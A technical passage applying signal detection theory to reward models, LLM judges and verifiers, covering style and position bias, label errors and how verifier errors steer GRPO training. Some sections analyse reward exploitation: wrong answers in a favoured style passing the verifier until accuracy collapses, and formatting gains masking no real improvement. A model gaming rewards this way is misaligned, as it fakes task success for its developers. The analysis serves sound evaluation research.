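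*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides the necessary split. It pairs correct with wrong responses on chat, code, maths and safety, and each response comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The correct response has the more elaborate style in "Easy" pairs, the wrong one does in "Hard" pairs, and the styles match in "Normal" pairs. H is the accuracy on Easy pairs, and F is 1 minus the accuracy on Hard pairs. The last three rows of the table follow from H and F.

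| | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Nemotron-340B-Reward | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.0% | 81.0% | 57.5% |
| Normal | 74.7% | 71.4% | 67.6% |
| Hard | 46.6% | 56.1% | 69.4% |
| Average | 70.1% | 69.5% | 64.8% |
| d′ | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| b (towards elaborate style) | 0.93 | 0.51 | −0.22 |
| Normal accuracy predicted from d′ | 72% | 70% | 64% |

These models are from 2024 or earlier. Skywork and Nemotron have almost the same average accuracy, but Skywork discriminates slightly better and has nearly twice the style bias. SOLAR has a slight bias toward plainer responses.

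The Normal pairs provide a check because style cannot favour either response. The predictions for them are 2 to 4 points too low. A likely reason is that the style bonus varies from pair to pair, which lowers the estimate of d′ just as varying position bias does. The formulas also assume that the quality gap is the same in Easy and Hard pairs. RM-Bench comes close to meeting this assumption by rewriting the same responses, but a short version may leave out something that made the original good. In ordinary data, where longer responses often contain more useful content, part of b could reflect quality.

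Hard accuracy alone cannot separate style bias from poor discrimination. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) edited five reward models and raised their average Hard accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8%. Either a smaller style bias or better discrimination could produce this gain. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports accuracy on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs for a reward model retrained on reweighted data. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. By the formulas, bias (b) fell from 0.95 to 0.33 and discrimination (d′) fell from 0.68 to 0.56, so the gain on Hard pairs came entirely from reduced bias. Accuracy on Normal pairs fell by 1.5 points, which also suggests a small loss of discrimination.

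The direction of a feature offset can differ between models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer to a maths problem and a correct one that was either short or wordy. An older model preferred wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised wordiness enough to choose short wrong answers over long correct ones. All five models penalised answers that began by admitting uncertainty. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions also depended on whether the correct answer was A, B, C or D. In a scalar reward model, this kind of position bias is a feature offset, because the letter is part of the response.

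### Offsets that nobody has named

A developer can calculate b only for a feature that someone has thought to test. Suppose a scalar reward model favours numbered lists exactly as judge B favours the first slot. A developer who splits the pairs by which response has a list finds a d′ of 1.07, the same as judge B's. Without that split, the developer sees only the average accuracy of 70%, estimates a d′ of 0.74, and mistakes the effect of the offset for weaker discrimination.

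Many small offsets have the same effect. Let s be the standard deviation of the total unnamed bonus for one response relative to the other, in the same units as d′. If the bonuses follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, they add s² to the variance of the difference in evidence, which was 2. The measured discrimination is then:

measured d′ = d′ / √(1 + s²/2)

With a d′ of 1.5 and an s of 2, a test would measure only 0.87.

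A scalar reward model gives the same response practically the same score every time, so the errors that signal detection theory calls noise are not random. They come from the model's reactions to particular details of the text, and a longer list of features would explain some of them. The split between discrimination and response bias therefore depends on which features the tester has listed, and a low d′ does not prove that a model cannot recognise quality.

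In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) identified an offset that earlier tests had not named. They compared the average scores that five reward models gave many language models with the language models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes. The scores and ratings mostly agreed, but the reward models overrated some language models, all of which had been trained on preferences. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model, sometimes scored higher than much stronger ones.

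The researchers measured the offset by comparing Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO with GPT-4o-mini. Chatbot Arena ratings, though on a different scale, use the Bradley–Terry model, so they predict how often each model should win. The researchers looked for the Δ that, when added to all of Gemma's scores, made its average win probability match the prediction. They then used the corrected scores to relabel 20,000 pairs and trained each reward model further on them.

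With the correction, the Skywork reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 88.4% to 89.4% on Easy and from 47.5% to 49.3% on Hard. By the formulas, d′ rose from 0.80 to 0.87 and the style bias stayed at about 0.89. Training on the same pairs without the correction changed almost nothing. In a test that accounts only for length and Markdown, correcting this offset would therefore appear as an improvement in discrimination.

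Alternatively, the model may have learned to recognise quality better, because the corrected labels contained new information about which responses people prefer. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that their method makes reward models less sensitive to style, but the RM-Bench figures don't support this for length and Markdown. In the other four reward models, d′ and the style bias both rose slightly.

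Authorship probably stands in for many smaller features of a model's writing. In the relabelled data, responses with emojis won 2.4 times for every loss before the correction and 0.6 times for every loss after it. The mismatch also varied by topic, from 0.32 for maths and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions on the researchers' scale, so a single Δ is only an average. Fein and colleagues found related evidence in five other reward models, whose scores correlated weakly with how typical a response was of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value.

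Some researchers are trying to find unnamed offsets automatically. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs and identified six suspicious preferences, including ones for redundant detail, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the RewardBench 2 data for surface features that predict which response is labelled as better. None of its 95 candidate features held up in the part on precise instructions, either because no such feature exists there or because the candidates could not describe it.

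## Does response bias really vary independently of discrimination?

The formulas for d′ and c turn any pair of hit and false-alarm rates into two numbers, even if a single cause determines both. If the numbers reflect two separate properties, a change that affects only a model's readiness to give a certain answer should change c but not d′. Kornbrot describes this invariance as a key feature of any measure of discrimination, which should not depend on rewards or on how common each kind of case is. In many experiments on human perception and memory, d′ passed this test.

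If a manipulation of response bias changes the measures of both bias and discrimination, the two measures still describe the reward model's errors, but they do not identify two separate causes. A developer who adjusts the criterion might then change discrimination as well.

Finding no significant change in d′ is not enough to pass the test, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Usami and colleagues therefore call for an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how large a change would matter, then checks that the plausible range for the actual change lies within that limit. Usami and colleagues' own strict-tie prompt could not meet this standard.

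### Changing the temperature

Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* tested whether temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses words, acts as a criterion. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 answers. The evidence for each answer was the average log-probability the model assigned to its tokens. If temperature moved only the criterion, AUC would change by at most 0.016, a limit Cacioli derived from simulations.

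AUC increased from the lowest temperature to the highest in every combination of model and question set, by between 0.071 and 0.146. The criterion, c, also changed. For Llama-3-8B-Base on one question set, AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86 and c from −2.51 to −1.43, while the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%.

This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. Raising the temperature changes the answers that the model writes, so each temperature produced a different set of correct and wrong answers to tell apart. Paying people to be cautious, by contrast, does not change the pictures they are looking at. The models also never accepted or rejected an answer, so it is unclear what decision the criterion c describes. A follow-up paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), acknowledges that free-form question answering does not contain the two-way decision that the theory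 assumes.

A smaller experiment in the original study is harder to dismiss. It used a system prompt that asked for caution, which should have affected only bias. The prompt moved c by only 0.01 to 0.11 but lowered discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25. It also made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions.

### Changing the system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied real decisions by giving 13 models safe and unsafe requests. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, so a lower c means a greater willingness to refuse. They used eight families of system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each family included vague prompts, explicit prompts, and explicit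 prompts with a rule for uncertain cases.

The table shows partial η², the share of the variation in a measure that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| | Prompt family: d′ | Prompt family: c | Clarity: d′ | Clarity: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | 0.080 | 0.286 | 0.014 | 0.188 |
| Ten open-weight models, 850 requests | 0.063 | 0.360 | 0.002 | 0.260 |
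| All 13 models, the same 28 requests | 0.060 | 0.215 | 0.013 | 0.098 |

The three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each because of cost. Only eight of the requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe, so the frontier models' individual d′ values are unreliable. Excluding these models strengthens the contrast between c and d′.

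The contrast also holds when measured in d′ and c, although it is smaller. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models moved in this direction. The largest reported difference in d′ between families is 0.21. A change of 0.21 in d′ moves z(H) and z(F) by only about 0.1 each, whereas a change of 0.25 in c moves both by 0.25. The prompts therefore affected error rates mainly by shifting the criterion, but they also had some effect on d′. Only clarity had no significant effect on d′, with averages between 2.35 and 2.41.

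The measurements depend on Llama-3.1-8B, which classified each response without seeing the request. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 69% of 105 responses from the frontier models. Most disagreements were about replies that offered a safe alternative, which the analysis counts as non-refusals.

### Changing the stated base rate

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, came closest to the classic psychological experiment. Six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a person or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts (chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries). Laubrock also told the models, in an added sentence, that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The higher figure should make a model more likely to answer "AI" without helping it tell the texts apart.

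Laubrock calculated d′ from the area under the ROC curve of the models' log-odds, so it did not depend on the threshold. In 24 of 72 comparisons, c did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. In the other 48, c moved towards "AI". Only 14 comparisons were free of such ceiling effects, and c shifted reliably in all of them. d′ shifted reliably in 3 of the 14, and its average shift across all 14 was 0.10.

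This is good evidence that discrimination and response bias can be separated, but it doesn't show that d′ stays perfectly constant. If d′ never changed, we would expect reliable changes by chance in about one of the 14 comparisons, and in about four of all 72. Laubrock found 28 across the 72. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction and averaged 0.14, compared with 1.19 for c.

The shifts in log-odds suggest a reason. Raising the prior probability of "AI" from 20% to 80% should raise an ideal observer's log-odds for "AI" by ln 16 = 2.77 on every text. The base models' log-odds shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average, but each model's shift was nearly the same on every text. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by more than the ideal, up to 10.93 on average, and the amount varied greatly between texts. An equal shift on every text moves only the criterion, but an unequal shift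 can also change how the texts rank by log-odds, which changes d′.

The same experiments produced errors that no response bias could explain. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it tended to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A bias towards either answer would not change the order of the texts.

### Evidence closer to reward models

These three studies concern factual answers, refusals and judgments of authorship, not reward models. Judges that accept or reject answers are more like reward models, since they act as verifiers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models assess answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. Plausible explanations made the judges more lenient, lowering c by about 0.4 on average. The average change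 in d′ was between +0.04 and +0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

Individual judges differed from the average. By the formulas for verifiers, a plain explanation lowered InternVL3.5-8B's c from −0.5 to −1.5 and its d′ from 0.7 to 0.4. GPT-5.6 Luna's c barely changed, but its d′ rose from 0.2 to 0.7. Each judge saw only 180 answers, so some of these differences are probably noise. An explanation may also contain useful information, so adding one doesn't manipulate bias alone.

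Instructions can move a judge's criterion. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four judges a more lenient rubric, which changed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts. At least 99% of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", and changes were more common on ambiguous items. A pure shift in the criterion would produce this pattern, but d′ could still have changed if the new verdicts fell disproportionately on items that really were unsafe.

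Stable accuracy does not show that discrimination stayed constant either. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), more detailed prompts cut judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3% across 60 designs. For an unbiased verifier, that accuracy range corresponds to a d′ of 2.9 to 4.2.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* separates bias from discrimination more cleanly, though for decisions about whether to use a tool. The researchers added a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, which made it more likely to act, and then trained the original model to imitate the altered one. In four models, this moved the criterion without significantly changing discrimination. Training on correct answers instead raised discrimination but also moved the criterion. It may therefore be possible to adjust bias alone, even if ordinary training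 changes both.

The criterion can have more than one cause. The same researchers reversed the question, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. In 4 of 16 models, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "no". Developers could check a verifier the same way, by asking whether a response is wrong instead of whether it is correct.

No published study appears to have fitted the full model, with unequal spreads and a criterion, to a scalar reward model and then tested it for invariance. Published analyses tend to go no further than the area under the ROC curve (AUC). *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares a reward model's scores with a verifier's verdicts and reports a mean AUC of 0.79 and a median of 0.92. *UniScale* (2026) describes 105,840 scores from a verifier. The scores of correct answers clustered near 1, with a standard deviation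 of 0.18, and those of wrong answers were more spread out. This hints at unequal spread but does not measure it in the required sense, because stretching the crowded top of the scale would change both standard deviations without changing the ROC curve.

### When the curves have unequal spreads

Suppose that a verifier's evidence for wrong responses has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its evidence for correct responses has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. With a threshold at k, z(F) = −k and z(H) = (μ − k)/σ. Substituting one into the other gives:

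z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(F)

If we plot z(H) against z(F) for many thresholds, the points lie on a straight line. Its slope, s = 1/σ, is the spread for wrong responses divided by the spread for correct ones. A slope of 1 means equal spread. At any other slope, the usual d′ depends on the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = sμ + (1 − s)k

The table shows a verifier with a μ of 2 and a slope of 0.6.

| Threshold k | H | F | c | d′ |
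|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | +0.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | +1.0 | 2.0 |

Moving only the threshold has raised d′ by two thirds. A developer who made this verifier stricter would seem to have improved its discrimination. An apparent failure of invariance may therefore come from the assumption of equal spread rather than a real link between bias and discrimination.

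The same algebra shows how much a pure shift in the criterion changes d′:

change in d′ = 2(1 − s)/(1 + s) × change in c

Cai and colleagues assumed equal spread, which implies a slope of 1. If their judges had a slope of 1.2, lowering c by 0.4 would raise d′ by 0.07 without any gain in discrimination, which is about the increase they measured. If the slope were 0.8, the same shift would lower d′ by 0.09, so the small measured increase would understate a real gain of roughly 0.15. Single pairs of hit and false-alarm rates are not enough to tell which slope is right.

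Estimates of the slope for language models are unstable. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, the slope was between 0.52 and 0.84 in all 42 conditions, which would mean that the evidence for correct answers was always more variable than the evidence for incorrect ones. Cacioli then reanalysed the same answers, along with those of a fourth model. The new analysis divided the scores into 8 groups of equal size instead of 20 intervals of equal width, and corrected many labels. The table gives the slopes for one question set at a temperature of 1.

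| | Original analysis | New groups, old labels | New groups, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Most of the change apparently came from the grouping, which for Llama-3-8B-Base reversed which kind of answer had the wider spread. There was already a sign of this in the original study. Besides measuring the slopes of the plotted lines, it fitted the two bell curves directly and got ratios of 0.88 and 1.17 for the two Llama models, close to the later values. Unequal spread therefore looks real for some models, but a value measured on one model can't safely be applied to another, least of all to a reward model.

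With enough data, developers can replace d′ with a measure that allows for the slope:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (value of z(H) where z(F) = 0)

For the verifier with the slope of 0.6, dₐ is 1.46 at every threshold. The area under the curve is Φ(dₐ/√2), or 0.85. Calculating the area directly from the scores is safer still, because it does not assume that the scores follow bell curves. The area does not measure the criterion, however, so a developer who wants to know how strict the model is must also report the threshold or the two error rates.

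Both measures need several points on the ROC curve. A scalar reward model's scores already provide them, but a pass-or-fail verifier has to give graded ratings or judge the same responses under several prompts of different strictness. At least three points are needed to check whether the line is straight, since any two points fit a line. Varying the prompt is risky because it could also change discrimination, which would put the points on different curves.

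The points must also contain enough responses. At the lowest temperature, Mistral's dₐ had a 95% range of 1.51 to 4.55 despite 5,000 questions, because some score intervals were nearly empty. Its AUC there had a range of only 0.61 to 0.63.

### When bias depends on the quality gap

In the two-alternative model, a pairwise judge has the same position bias, b, for all pairs, but inconsistency rates alone cannot show whether b is constant. Suppose a judge has no position bias on easy pairs, where one response is clearly better, but a strong bias on hard pairs, where it is unsure. The pooled row below shows what a developer would calculate from a test set with equal numbers of each.

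| | H | F | d′ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Hard pairs | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Pooled | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The pooled values are wrong for both kinds of pair. Subtracting the pooled bias from every comparison would raise accuracy on the hard pairs from 58% to 63%. On the easy pairs, it would create a bias towards the second slot and lower accuracy from 98% to 96%.

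Ignoring position altogether causes a related error. Some methods for ranking language models estimate how strongly each judge's preferences follow differences in quality. *OSCAR* (2026) describes the chance that a judge picks the better response, averaged over both orders, as:

½[σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)]

Here x is the quality gap, γ is the judge's discrimination, β is its position effect, and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. *OSCAR* proves that fitting such a judge without β always underestimates γ. With γ, β and x all equal to 1, the judge picks the better response 69% of the time. A model without a position effect would estimate γ as 0.80, wrongly attributing a fifth of the judge's discrimination to noise.

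The remedy is to estimate d′ and b separately at each level of difficulty. If the bias is constant, [z(H) + z(F)]/√2 will be the same at every level, while d′ grows with the quality gap between the responses. The levels must come from human ratings or from responses of known quality. Grouping pairs by the judge's own confidence or consistency would sort them partly by the bias the test is meant to measure.

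Measuring b at four difficulty levels as precisely as judge B's was measured earlier would take about 100 pairs in each order at every level. The easiest level would need more, because a judge's bias is hard to estimate when it makes almost no mistakes.

### When the labels are wrong

Random label errors lower the measured d′, as they did for judge B, and can also make the measured d′ depend on the criterion. Suppose a verifier has a true d′ of 1.54, and a random tenth of the labels are wrong in a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong responses. The measured d′ is 1.18 if the verifier's c is 0, but 1.02 if its c is +1.5. A developer who made this verifier stricter would see measured discrimination fall although true discrimination had not changed.

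Automatic checkers often make one-sided labelling errors. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used checkers of maths answers by giving them the reference answers as responses. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. A checker that rejects correct answers labels them as wrong in the test set, so a good reward model that accepts them appears to raise false alarms.

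The size of this effect depends on the policy. Suppose that a checker marks a fifth of correct responses as wrong and makes no other mistakes. The lenient verifier from the first section, with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, would show the following results:

| | True values | Policy correct 50% of the time | Policy correct 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured F | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
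| Measured d′ | 1.54 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| Measured c | −0.51 | −0.62 | −0.80 |

As the policy improves during training, a larger share of the responses labelled "wrong" are actually correct. The same verifier therefore seems to become both less discriminating and more lenient.

Label errors can also inflate discrimination. In a human check, the automatic scoring in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* missed about 30% of the correct answers, so the study treated its dₐ values as lower bounds. Cacioli later found that the scorer had missed far more correct answers from some models than from others, often because the answer was inside a longer sentence. After the correction, Mistral's dₐ fell from 1.48 to 1.12, and the model dropped from first to third of four. The scorer had presumably been rejecting correct answers that Mistral also gave low probabilities, which made those probabilities look more informative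 than they were.

Checking a random sample of labels by hand gives an estimate of the error rates. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random and the test set is balanced, the true rates follow from the measured ones, H′ and F′:

H = [(1 − e)H′ − eF′] / (1 − 2e)

F = [(1 − e)F′ − eH′] / (1 − 2e)

With an e of 0.1, the correction changes measured rates of 0.85 and 0.45 to 0.9 and 0.4, the lenient verifier's true values. It also increases sampling noise in the difference between the two rates by 25%, so the test needs about 56% more responses to keep the same precision. If errors depend on the length or format of an answer, a single e is not enough, and the hand-checked sample has to be large enough to estimate an error rate for each kind of answer.

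## What does each error do in reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards?

When a verifier supplies the reward, a false alarm makes the policy more likely to repeat a wrong response, and a miss (failing a correct response) makes it less likely to repeat a correct one. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) conclude that, for GRPO, whether such errors only slow the policy's progress or reverse it depends on Youden's index J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Since J follows from d′ and c, the theory predicts how poor discrimination and response bias each affect training. However, it assumes random errors, and experiments with other errors have produced very different results.

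### From verdicts to learning

Suppose the policy answers a certain prompt wrongly with probability p. The verifier has a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, and only a response's correctness affects its chance of passing. The share of responses that pass is then:

q = (1 − p)H + pF

With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation σ in a large group is √(q(1 − q)). GRPO therefore gives correct responses an average advantage of (H − q)/σ and wrong ones (F − q)/σ. The difference between them is:

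advantage gap = (H − F)/σ = J/σ

The next step is to work out how this gap changes the policy. A wrong response occurs with probability p and moves the log-odds of answering wrongly by 1 − p for each unit of advantage. A correct response occurs with probability 1 − p and moves them by p in the opposite direction. The average step is therefore p(1 − p) times the gap. Converting log-odds back to a probability brings in p(1 − p) again, because probabilities near 0 or 1 barely move. With a learning rate of η, this gives:

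rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Only J can be negative, so its sign determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the policy improves. If J is negative, p rises towards 1. If J is 0, p has no trend, although chance differences between small groups still make it wander. A policy that never answers the prompt correctly stays at p = 1 with any verifier, because there is no correct response to reinforce.

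In this model, random errors with a positive J slow learning without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. By their formula, this holds when half of the responses are wrong, but the slowdown grows as the policy improves. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as nearly all responses become correct, so GRPO magnifies the few differences that remain. A verifier that fails some correct responses keeps σ large. If it misjudges a quarter of correct responses and a quarter of wrong ones, the policy learns at half the speed it would with a perfect verifier when half of its responses are wrong, at a third when a tenth are wrong, and at about a ninth when one in a hundred is wrong.

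Errors do change the end point if developers add a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards a reference model. Then p settles between 0 and its value in the reference model. The smaller J is, the closer p stays to that value, and longer training does not change this.

### What discrimination and bias do to J

The definitions of d′ and c give z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, so:

J = Φ(d′/2 − c) − Φ(−d′/2 − c)

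| | c = 0 | c = +1 or −1 | c = +2 or −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| d′ = 1 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| d′ = 2 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Φ is an increasing function, so H exceeds F whenever d′ is above zero, however strict or lenient the verifier is. In this model, response bias can slow learning almost to a halt but cannot reverse it. Learning reverses only if d′ is below zero, meaning wrong responses tend to produce more evidence of correctness than correct ones.

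A strong bias can still do more harm than poor discrimination. A verifier with a d′ of 2 and a c of 2 has a lower J than an unbiased verifier with a d′ of 0.5.

### Strict verifiers on hard prompts

The speed of learning also depends on σ, and therefore on how hard the prompt is for the policy. The lenient and strict verifiers from the first section both have a J of 0.5. If half of the policy's responses are correct, both produce an advantage gap of 1.05. If only 10% are correct, the gap is 1.40 for the strict verifier and 1.01 for the lenient one. If 90% are correct, these two figures swap.

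The next table compares three verifiers, each with a d′ of 1, on a prompt that the policy gets wrong 90% of the time. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in training runs.

| | Strict (c = 1) | Neutral (c = 0) | Lenient (c = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Share of responses that pass | 9% | 35% | 72% |
| Advantage gap J/σ, very large groups | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
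| Groups of eight with eight equal verdicts | 47% | 3% | 7% |
| Advantage gap, groups of eight | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

In very large groups, the strict verifier is slightly better than the neutral one despite its lower J. It passes few responses, so σ is small and each pass gets a large advantage. But in almost half of groups of eight, it fails every response, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. The neutral verifier is clearly best in the last row, which averages GRPO's advantages over all possible groups of eight. With groups of 64, the size used in the original GRPO experiments, the strict verifier is slightly ahead again, at 0.82 to 0.80.

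A strict verifier therefore suits hard prompts only if the groups are large enough to contain some passes.

In practice, all the responses in a group get the same verdict, and so give no learning signal, more often than the overall pass rate alone would suggest. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined 24,998 groups of responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Such groups were 6.3 to 6.5 times as common as they would be if every response had the same independent chance of passing. Some of this excess would arise even with a perfect verifier, because some prompts are much harder than others. But the verifier's errors also tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.53 within groups.

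### Testing the sign of J

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and a random draw then decided whether the reward followed that verdict or the opposite one. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table shows how often the model's first attempt at a new problem was correct after training, compared with 12.8% before training.

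| J | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F | Correct after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The runs stopped while the scores were still far apart, so the experiment does not show that noisy and clean training eventually reach the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about this.

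Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the strict one, which missed 70% of correct programs, produced a better policy than the lenient one, which passed 70% of wrong programs. The start of training explains this better than the end. At 12.8% accuracy, the formula gives an advantage gap of 1.56 for the strict verifier and 0.68 for the lenient one. In groups of eight, the gaps are 0.75 and 0.60, a smaller difference in the same direction. Rad and colleagues connect the result with their analysis of the end of training, but that analysis favours the lenient verifier, since σ shrinks to zero only if every correct response passes.

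The collapse in the last row was much faster than the equation predicts. With a J of −0.1, the advantage gap at the start is only about −0.2, smaller in magnitude than in any row with a positive J. Rad and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. As the policy gets worse, its responses may become longer, and the training software gives a reward of 0 to any response it cuts off. This adds misses and lowers J further.

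### A grid of error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, provide a second test. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed. They used 25 combinations of five miss rates and five false-alarm rates, from 5% to 50%. The policy scored 0.487 before training. Training without errors raised this to a best score of 0.900, averaged over four runs.

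| J | Number of settings | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 19 | 0.860 to 0.906 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.851 to 0.888 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.823 to 0.843 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.781 |

These results fit the prediction that a positive J is enough for learning. Scores barely fell until J dropped below 0.3. The result at a J of 0 does not seem to fit. The policy should not have improved at all, but it made 71% of the gain it made with error-free rewards.

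The main reason is probably that a response without a code block always received −0.25, a penalty the noise did not affect. Early responses often ran out of space before reaching an answer, so the policy could raise its score just by learning to finish with some code. The reward therefore still carried information at a J of 0, even though the test results carried none. Plesner and colleagues say that they cannot separate better formatting from better programming in these gains.

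The score of 0.781 also comes from a single random seed and is the highest value reached during training. In a related experiment with four seeds, Plesner and colleagues reversed all of a group's test results with 50% probability, which also gives a J of 0. The best scores averaged 0.599, but the average late in training was 0.355, below the starting score, with a standard deviation of 0.339 between runs. Random drift would produce roughly this pattern. The J = 0 result in the grid therefore doesn't confirm the theory and is at most weak evidence against it.

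The grid also can't show whether misses or false alarms do more harm. For each group, the researchers made two random draws, one that could turn every pass into a fail and one that could turn every fail into a pass. If exactly one change happened, all the test-based rewards in the group became equal and gave the policy no information about correctness. If both happened, the ranking was reversed. With both rates at 30%, 49% of groups kept the right ranking, 42% lost it and 9% had it reversed. Swapping the miss rate and the false-alarm rate leaves these shares unchanged, so differences between mirrored settings reflect little except chance. The best score was 0.860 with 50% misses and 15% false alarms, and 0.886 with the rates swapped. With 50% misses and 5% false alarms, the best score was instead higher than with the rates swapped, at 0.896 compared with 0.878.

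### The same J with different results

Whether the responses in a group share their errors also matters. Plesner and colleagues got an average best score of 0.891 when they reversed the results for a random tenth of groups, and 0.864 when they reversed the results for a random tenth of individual responses, although J was 0.8 in both cases. The second average comes from only two runs.

Rad and colleagues' formula may explain this. If only a tenth of the responses are wrong, a perfect verifier produces an advantage gap of 3.33. Reversing whole groups leaves the spread of rewards within each group, σ, unchanged, so the average gap falls by a fifth, to 2.67. Reversing individual responses also increases σ, which lowers the gap further, to 2.08.

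Other results on random errors vary more than the theory allows. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, even though J was 0.4.

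In another experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from random rewards, which have a J of 0, and 29.1 points from correct ones. With random rewards, other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. GRPO's limit on the size of each update may amplify behaviors the model already has, or the model may have already seen the test questions. Either way, a rising score does not prove that the verifier's J is positive.

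### When one style of wrong answer passes

The most important assumption in the theory is that all wrong answers have the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that correct answers pass 70% of the time, wrong answers in one style pass 90% of the time, and other wrong answers pass 10% of the time. If a tenth of the wrong answers are in that style, F is 18% and J is 0.52, which looks safe. The overall d′ is 1.4, but d′ between correct answers and wrong answers in that style is −0.8.

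A simple selection model shows what could happen if half of the responses start out correct and the share of each kind of response grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its pass rate minus the average pass rate. Accuracy first rises from 50% to 77%, because correct answers and wrong answers in the favoured style both displace the other wrong answers. At that peak, three quarters of the wrong answers are in the favoured style, F has reached 70%, and J is 0. Accuracy then falls towards zero.

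The sign of J gives the right direction at every moment in this example, but J changes as the policy changes. Rad and colleagues note that their equation describes only the current direction if the error rates drift, and they kept the rates fixed in their experiments. Training can therefore fail even if J was reassuring when measured beforehand.

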